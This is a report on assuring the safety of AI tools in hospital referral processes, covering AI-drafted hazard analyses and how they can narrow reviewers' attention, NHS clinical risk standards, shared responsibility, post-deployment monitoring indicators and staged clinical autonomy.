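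Models can also draft defeaters for an assurance case. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* studies this idea using data that include 171 generated defeaters for two industrial cases, a car's adaptive cruise control and the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts scored whether each defeater gave a specific flaw, its place in the argument and a reason to worry about it. One useful defeater was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of beam.

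In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) found that two experts gave the same score to the reasons for the cruise control defeaters in 42 of 75 cases, about as often as chance would produce. The experts agreed more on the other parts, but their agreement was never more than moderate. Whether most generated defeaters are judged good may therefore depend heavily on who rates them.

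Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to score defeaters, using those on which the experts had agreed, and report an average F1 score of 0.84 out of 1. Such software can score consistently, but the defeaters that experts agree on are probably easier to judge. Matching an expert's score also does not show that answering the defeater would make anything safer. A team can at least use the template by Gohar and colleagues to record that a model wrote the defeater.

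### The competence shadow

A draft can also cause harm when every entry is correct. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an AI draft narrows what the reviewer thinks to look for. If a draft for the referral process lists ranking errors, bad summaries and software failures, the reviewer will probably check those entries and may never ask about telephone calls.

Siddique attributes this to four effects. The draft sets the categories in which reviewers think. Checking its entries takes time they could have spent looking for other hazards. Reviewers who think of a hazard the AI did not mention may doubt themselves and drop it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

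Siddique's formal model gives each effect a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies them. With example values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, the product s is about 0.10, so the reviewer keeps only a tenth of their usual ability to find what the draft missed. If q_AI is the share of hazards in the draft and q_H is the share the engineer would find alone, then for one reviewer:

share found = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × s × q_H

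Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which the AI finds 65 and an engineer working alone would find 85. The engineer would normally find about 30 of the 35 hazards missing from the AI's draft, but finds only three after reading it. The total is 68, 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone. By this formula, the AI would have to find about 84 of the 100 hazards for an engineer reviewing its draft to end up with as many as one working alone. Siddique gives the threshold as 74, which does not fit the formula.

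This argument is theoretical. Siddique chose the values for illustration and calls for controlled studies to measure them. The paper cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI for a task beyond its abilities. That result, like the experiments on automation bias in clinicians, makes the argument plausible but does not show how large the four effects are in safety engineering.

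The formula also assumes that the reviewer keeps every correct entry, and it leaves out the time spent on false ones. It treats the hazards the AI missed as no harder for the engineer to find than any others. If they are harder, the total will be lower still.

### Whether to analyse first and ask the model afterwards

Siddique compares four ways of working with AI, but the calculations use different assumptions. The one for separate work assumes three engineers, and only the one for reviewing a draft includes time pressure. The last two columns below apply Siddique's formulas and example values to a single engineer for all four ways of working.

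| Arrangement | Hazards found, according to Siddique | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer works without AI | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer and AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| AI only helps with formatting and paperwork | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Engineer analyses first, then asks AI for gaps | 90% | 90% | 67% |

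Engineers who have the full time do much better when they analyse first than when they review a draft. This advantage disappears if managers cut their time by 40%, so a hospital that has its engineers analyse first also has to protect their time.

Small differences in the table mean little. For example, an engineer and an AI working separately appear to find slightly fewer hazards between them than an engineer alone, even though adding a second list cannot remove hazards from the first. This is because the formula for separate work includes a blind spot shared by people and AI, which the figure for an engineer alone leaves out.

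Having the engineers analyse first is still a sensible default. It gives the hospital a list that the AI has not influenced, so the team can see which hazards only the engineers found and which only the AI added. It also preserves what the engineers learn from the work. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, argues that the value of a hazard analysis or safety case lies in the insight people gain by producing it, and that nobody can judge this from the document alone. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people write good cases because they struggle or in spite of it. If the struggle makes cases good, starting from a fluent AI draft could remove that benefit. Engineers who map the referral process themselves are also more likely to talk to a clerk than engineers who start with a finished table.

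### What a model can know about undocumented skill

A model given only the hospital's written procedure cannot establish that clerks there telephone family doctors. It might suggest that they could, because its training data describe similar work elsewhere.

In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025) asked Google Bard, an early chatbot, to model how an English hospital arranges an emergency CT scan. Bard listed eight functions but left out how the patient gets from the emergency department to the scanner. One of the researchers knew the pathway, so they could point out the gap, and Bard then added the request for a porter and the journey.

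The variation in Bard's output was mainly error or failure to follow the rules. The output did not include, for instance, that a radiologist may finish a complicated report before looking at new requests. When the researchers told Bard to criticise the model as an experienced radiographer, it added staff shortages, the balancing of several factors in triage, and frequent changes to scan settings. Newer language models would probably need less prompting. But these are common features of radiology departments, and a language model can list them without information about a particular department.

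Role play can also lead an analyst to record a safeguard that does not exist. A model asked to speak as a booking clerk may describe a sensible check that nobody in the office performs. It is safer to turn each suggestion into a question for the staff, such as "What do you do when a letter seems incomplete?"

A test cannot show whether a model would detect that a local practice is missing from a description if the model wrote the description itself. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 generate accident scenarios for a nuclear plant and then assess the chance of human error in them, and two experts reviewed the analysis. This test can show how well the model applies the method, but not whether it would detect such an omission.

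Fuller descriptions can help. Tetteh and colleagues gave their tool a 66-word and a 490-word description of the same system. The analysis covered four of the traceability rules with the shorter description and eight with the longer one. The shorter description omitted the part of the tool that compares several models, and the resulting analysis omitted the rule about it. But the longer description also produced a longer analysis, which had more chances to match a keyword, and the analysis from a 227-word description covered only three rules.

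Observation notes and interview transcripts should help more than a longer version of the official procedure, because they contain facts that the procedure lacks. If a clerk mentions the calls in an interview, an AI model can add them to a FRAM model or generate questions about what would happen if they stopped. It could also compare five clerks' accounts and list where they differ. It could not supply a cue that no clerk put into words and no observer wrote down. Neither Tetteh and colleagues nor Sujan, Slater and Crumpton gave their AI models such material, so their results do not show how large the benefit would be.

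The hospital could measure this by having analysts first list the checks that staff perform but the procedure omits. The analysts would then give a model the procedure alone, add the observation notes, and finally add the transcripts. At each stage, they would count how many of the listed checks appear in the model's analysis and how many checks in it are invented. The hospital should tell the clerks before their interviews that an AI system will process what they say.

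## Who owns the case and what must be watched after deployment

Any analysis the hospital produces describes the referral process as it was when the analysts finished. A month later the supplier may update the AI tool, or an experienced clerk may resign. Somebody has to notice such changes and decide whether the argument for safety still holds. This is hard to arrange because no organisation controls the whole decision chain. The family practice writes the letter, a software company builds the tool and a laboratory issues the test results. The hospital controls only its own staff, screens and procedures.

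### One standard for the maker and one for the hospital

England's health service divides the duties between two standards. DCB0129 covers organisations that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers those that deploy them. Both kinds of organisation must keep a hazard log, write a safety case, and appoint a clinician as clinical safety officer to oversee the work.

| | Maker (DCB0129) | Deploying organisation (DCB0160) |
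|---|---|---|
| What it must show | It has reduced the product's risks to patients to an acceptable level | The product is acceptably safe with its own staff, systems and ways of working |
| What it must produce | A safety case report for the deploying organisation, including any risk controls left to that organisation | A local safety case and a decision on how much remaining risk to accept |
| Referral example | Tests of the rankings; a warning that summaries can omit details | Whether clerks see the letters; how staff cope when the tool is down |

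*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) points out that the hospital has a right to the maker's report. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, a maker can keep its risk file private and tell users only about the remaining risks.

The controls that the supplier passes on to the hospital are the riskiest part of this arrangement. The supplier's safety case might depend on a specialist reviewing every ranking, while the hospital's depends on the supplier's tests to justify a quick review. Each safety case would then rely on the other organisation's work as the main protection, although nobody had tested the tool and the review together. Passing on controls is normal. PRSB's *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written for the national standard on referral letters, has a separate section for hazards transferred to whoever implements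 the standard.

Other organisations in the chain neither make nor deploy the hospital's tool. Suppose a family practice buys software that listens to consultations and drafts referral letters. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK regulator does not treat such software as a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises or drafts for a clinician to review. The practice should still assess the risks of using it, but would have little reason to ask whether a hospital clerk can still tell from a letter that the doctor is worried. The hospital's assurance case assumes that family doctors write in their own words. The software would make that assumption false, and nobody would have a duty to tell the hospital.

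Shahidipour explains that the standards cover only risks to patients, so a hospital can comply without considering whether clerks will be blamed for the tool's mistakes. The standards apply to medical software that is part of a health IT system, but not to standalone medical software, even inside the NHS. Whether they apply to the referral tool could therefore depend on how the hospital connects it to the booking system.

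According to NHS England's supporting information for *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must legally "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This duty is weaker than a requirement to comply, although NHS England describes both standards as mandatory. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026. In 11 earlier focus groups, participants wanted to keep the standards and make them easier to enforce. They also thought the standards did not adequately cover AI, work that crosses organisations or monitoring after launch.

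Many organisations do not follow the standards they already have. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) describes a survey of English hospital trusts and regional health boards. Of 14,848 digital technologies in use, 70% had no documented safety assurance and 17% were fully assured. The 211 organisations that responded had on average about one full-time safety officer each, or roughly 70 technologies per officer. Most officers had other duties, so they probably had less time for each technology than this ratio suggests. The survey left out family practices, where the referral chain begins.

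Whether a technology's paperwork is complete does not establish whether the technology is safe. Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, argues that the standards are the right instrument but that organisations now mostly complete the documents to satisfy procurement. Flashman's remedies include giving safety officers more time, authority and protection. Protection matters because an officer who finds that clerks have stopped calling may have to tell a senior manager to put the old screen back.

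### Shared duties and a single owner

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, had set up the Commission to advise the government. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the Commission proposed a "shared-responsibility model", with distinct duties for makers, health care providers, professionals and regulators. Contracts would state which risk controls the maker and the provider had each promised. The Commission hoped this would keep frontline staff from bearing all the responsibility after deployment. It also wanted regulation to continue throughout a product's life, better reporting of declining performance, and fines for makers that break the law.

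The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Most still have to become rules. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised to publish draft guidance by December on managing changes to AI devices, and to trial ways of monitoring the devices in use.

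Rosie Benneyworth, interim head of England's health safety investigation body, supported the shared model, saying in Taylor's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that managing AI safety is not any one organisation's responsibility. That is true of the work, but if nobody owns the assurance case for the whole process, each organisation can do its own part properly and still miss the late blood result that falls between their responsibilities.

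The British nuclear industry avoids this problem by giving the duty to one organisation. The licence holder for a nuclear site remains responsible for the site's safety case, even when contractors supply the equipment and write much of the argument. The Office for Nuclear Regulation applies this existing regime to AI. Under the principles it published with the American and Canadian regulators in 2024, the safeguards depend on how much the AI does on its own and how serious a failure would be.

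The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, also applies existing law. It expects employers to assess any use of AI that affects health and safety and to reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Designers and suppliers of equipment for use at work have separate duties, so buying a tool does not transfer all the responsibility to the buyer.

Nobody licenses a referral process, but the hospital is the obvious owner of its assurance case because it chooses the tool, decides what staff see on screen and can refuse to launch. The hospital cannot order a family practice to change its software, so it needs agreements for the parts it does not control, and the case should record who has agreed to what.

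The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Organisations that deploy them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the systems, and suspend their use if they present a serious risk.

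The Act requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The Pakistani trial with physicians trained in AI suggests that awareness is unlikely to be enough. A hospital could meet the Act's wording with a training course and a named reviewer, and still not know how many errors the reviewer catches.

When the Act passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply to listed uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so organisations should check which dates are in force. The Act may not cover software that only applies rules written by people. That could exclude a tool like Avola, the Dutch welfare software, although a wrongful refusal does the same damage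 whichever kind of software recommended it.

### Who is responsible and who gets the blame

After an accident, people often use "responsible" in several senses at once. Philippa Ryan and colleagues at the University of York developed a way to model responsibility that separates these senses. They ask whether "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" means that A had a duty, caused the event, is legally liable or deserves moral blame, and then map who has which duty. They applied the method to the Uber crash in Tempe and to a tool that predicts complications of diabetes.

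Suppose the summary omits a patient's earlier visits, the specialist confirms a routine ranking, and a cancer goes undiagnosed for three months. The specialist was part of the cause and had a duty to review the ranking. But the supplier had a duty to test the summaries, and a manager had decided to put the original letter behind two extra clicks. A simple model built before launch can show what each person would need to carry out their duty.

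| Occurrence | Who has the duty | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong ranking is corrected | Specialist | Time from managers; the letter on screen |
| A doubtful letter is queried | Booking office | Time for calls; a practice that answers |
| A late result reaches the specialist | Hospital and laboratory | A shared list of patients with open referrals |
| A model update is tested before use | Hospital | Advance notice from the supplier |

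If the entry in the last column is missing, the person named beside it cannot fulfil their duty. The hospital should then supply what is missing or give the duty to somebody else.

Ryan and colleagues are particularly concerned about the "liability sink", a person who absorbs the blame for an AI system's output without having much control over it. Tom Lawton and colleagues made the same argument about clinicians in 2024. A doctor may be blamed for accepting an AI tool's advice when it is wrong or for rejecting it when it is right. Either way, attention moves away from those who designed the tool and the working conditions. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

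The legal position varies. In England, an NHS trust normally pays compensation for its employees' negligence, so a specialist is more likely to face a disciplinary process or an investigation by the professional regulator than a personal bill. Either is still serious enough to influence how the specialist works. A specialist afraid of blame might overrule every routine ranking, which would fill the urgent queue and delay patients who need urgent care.

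There are good reasons to keep clinicians accountable. A doctor who must answer for a decision has a reason to open the letter when the summary looks odd, and the patient has an identifiable person to question. If everyone in the chain is a little responsible, the patient may receive several apologies but no explanation. Participants in a Harvard Medical School discussion agreed that clinicians should remain legally responsible for care, and they also wanted AI companies to accept part of the liability when widely used tools contribute to harm.

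The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's regulators of health professionals, wants clear rules on who is responsible for what, and at which point. It expects such rules to make professionals more confident about using AI.

These views conflict less than they appear to. Accountability protects patients when the accountable person can change the outcome. It is fair to hold a specialist responsible for a careless review if they had the letter, enough time and the authority to move an appointment. If the hospital allows 20 seconds for each referral, holding the specialist responsible for a missed detail will do little to protect the next patient, because the next specialist will be under the same time limit.

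### Turning assumptions into alarms

Once the hospital has assigned the duties, it needs to know when an assumption the case depends on is no longer true. For each important assumption, it can choose an indicator to measure, a threshold that triggers a response, and an action with a named person to carry it out. Without the action, the measurements may be reported without anyone responding to them.

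The two examples below use invented figures. Earlier, the clerks queried 31 of 2,400 letters in four weeks.

| | Clerks' telephone calls | Late test results |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Clerks see the original letters and query those that read wrong | Results issued after the ranking reach the specialist |
| Indicator | Letters queried by the whole office, per 2,400 received | Results that no specialist has opened two working days after the laboratory issued them |
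| Threshold | Fewer than 20 in four weeks | One result that suggests cancer, or 5% of all late results in a week |
| Action | Within a week, check that clerks have the letters and time to call, ask them what has changed, and repeat the test with old letters | Review the unopened results that day, move appointments if necessary, and trace the fault with the laboratory |
| Who acts | Clinical safety officer, with the head of the booking office | Specialist on duty, then the clinical safety officer |

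If the number of calls varies only by chance around 31, it will fall below 20 about once in five years. If the true rate halves, the indicator has about an 85% chance of detecting this in the first four weeks. The hospital might prefer to count only the calls that lead to a more urgent ranking, since those directly help patients, but there were only five. A threshold of fewer than two such calls would give a false alarm about every two years and have only a 29% chance of detecting a halving in the first four weeks.

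Real calls will not vary purely by chance. The number may drop when one of the two experienced clerks goes on holiday, which would show that the check depends on very few people. If the clerks also do badly on the test with old letters, a specialist should read the original letters until the hospital has restored the check. The hospital should keep the count out of staff appraisals so that it does not become a target.

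The second indicator needs data from outside the hospital. Hospital software can count results that arrive and stay unopened, but not results that never arrive, so an indicator based only on the hospital's records could look excellent even if every misdirected result went missing. The laboratory would have to supply a list of every result it had issued for patients with open referrals, which requires a data-sharing agreement.

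Research reports contain little sign of this kind of monitoring. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for them to continue overseeing the tool afterwards. Yesil's conclusion that oversight disappears once the software goes live is too strong, because researchers may finish writing before routine use begins or leave out arrangements that exist, and 12 studies cannot show what most hospitals do. The finding does suggest that hospitals will have trouble finding a tested model of continuing oversight in the research literature.

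HTN reports that 65% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence thought more needed to be done to monitor products in use, and that 73% thought the current rules were insufficient to ensure safety and performance. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so their views may not be typical.

### Reopening the analysis after a change or an incident

An indicator can take weeks to reach its threshold, but the hospital knows about many changes in advance. It should reopen the relevant part of the analysis before it changes the model, the screens, staffing levels, the urgency criteria or the timetable for specialist reviews. For example, if specialist reviews drop from twice a week to once, the hospital has to reconsider how long a wrong ranking can last, but not how accurately the tool reads letters.

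When the model is updated, the hospital should test more than its accuracy. A new version that makes fewer errors may make different ones, and the specialists have learned to recognise the old ones. The hospital should therefore repeat the test of the specialist's review using errors the new version has made. It should also compare old and new summaries of the same letters, because a shorter summary might omit the detail that used to prompt a call.

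In the United States, makers can get approval for some changes to their AI software in advance. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* explains that the Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance on this in December 2024. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will validate them. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new submission each time, so it can correct a faulty model sooner. But the plan covers the product, and the agency cannot know, for example, that clerks at one hospital rely on a line that the updated software leaves out of its summaries.

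The hospital's contract should therefore require notice of every update, including those a regulator has already approved. It should also give the hospital time to test an update and a way to return to the previous version. The Veterans Affairs analysis found that the people who maintained the alert rules often did not hear about suppliers' changes.

Incidents show where the assurance case was wrong. After a patient has waited too long, investigators should find the claim that was meant to rule this out and ask why it failed, because retraining the specialist would not correct a fault in the case. If the claim was false from the start, the hospital needs better evidence; if it became false later, a better indicator; and if nobody had considered the cause, a wider search for hazards.

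The clerks' calls can also supply this kind of information before anyone is harmed. The five calls that led to more urgent rankings were near misses. If the hospital records what was missing from each letter, it can tell the practice and the supplier. The record should take seconds to complete, because clerks who have to fill in a full incident form after every useful call will probably make fewer calls.

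A single hospital sees few serious errors, so it also needs to learn from others that use the same tool. According to the Academic Pediatric Association's *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), hospitals should include AI safety events in their existing incident systems and report them confidentially to independent bodies, with identifying details removed. Flashman similarly wants data on digital incidents in England to feed into the national system for learning from patient safety events. For this to work, the report form has to include a question about whether software played a part. A clerk who reports a delayed appointment may not know that an AI summary contributed to it.

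### Granting autonomy in stages

Monitoring becomes more important when an AI system acts before anyone has reviewed its decision. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after the prescriptions are issued. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

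The pilot starts with a condition where most mistakes can be corrected later. It produces evidence before physicians step back, but that evidence is limited at each stage. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be almost 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians notice every error, which is doubtful given the experiments on wrong advice.

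Physicians who check only a sample of prescriptions will take longer to find rare problems. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one prescription in 200, they would have to check about 600, which would take 30 weeks at 20 a week. They would probably find problems sooner if the sample included a larger share of unusual cases, such as patients who take several other drugs, than if it were purely random.

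*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of clinical autonomy. A level applies to one action in one workflow, so the same software can operate at several levels. The examples below are for the referral process.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The tool lists the patient's recent test results |
| A1 | Advice | The tool suggests a ranking, and the specialist decides before anyone books |
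| A2 | Action after a person confirms it | The tool prepares a booking, and the specialist approves each one |
| A3 | Delegated action within limits | The tool books certain routine appointments itself |
| A4 | Adaptive management over time | The tool manages the waiting list and adjusts its plans as new information arrives |

The two most important boundaries are between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, and between A2 and A3, where it begins to act without a person's informed approval of the particular case. By this definition, the Utah pilot moves from A2 to A3 after the 100th patient. It stays at A3 after the 500th, when physicians check fewer of the decisions.

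In the referral tool's case, the clerk has instructions to book whatever the ranking indicates, and the specialist may not review the booking for several days. Until then, the arrangement is arguably closer to A3 than to A1 under the scheme, although the supplier could describe the ranking as advice because a clerk makes the booking and a specialist reviews it. The hospital could return the arrangement to A1 by having the specialist decide before the clerk books, but this would delay the first booking.

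Liu and Liu recommend recording, for each action, what the system may do and under what conditions. They also recommend an "autonomy safety case" that links this permission to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks. Staff should withhold, downgrade or suspend the permission when the supporting conditions fail. A system may stay at A1 or A2 permanently instead of moving to greater autonomy.

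Utah's thresholds are concrete, but Liu and Liu better explain what should justify each step. A hospital could combine the two by letting the tool book routine appointments for one common condition after specialists had reviewed 1,000 of its proposed bookings and found no more than a stated number of dangerous errors. The hospital would go back to requiring approval for each booking if the specialists' test results fell, the supplier changed the model or late results stopped arriving. Liu and Liu have not shown that delegated action is safe, or that different people would assign the same level to the same system. They call for independent evaluation of the classification and its effects on care.

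Moving back down a level can be harder than moving up. The referral process handles about 115 letters each working day. If a specialist needs three minutes to approve each ranking, moving down would take almost six hours of specialist time a day. A hospital that has already given those hours to other clinics may keep the tool running after an alarm because it has no other way to clear the queue. The autonomy safety case should therefore name the people who would take over and show, with results from a recent drill, that they can handle the work.
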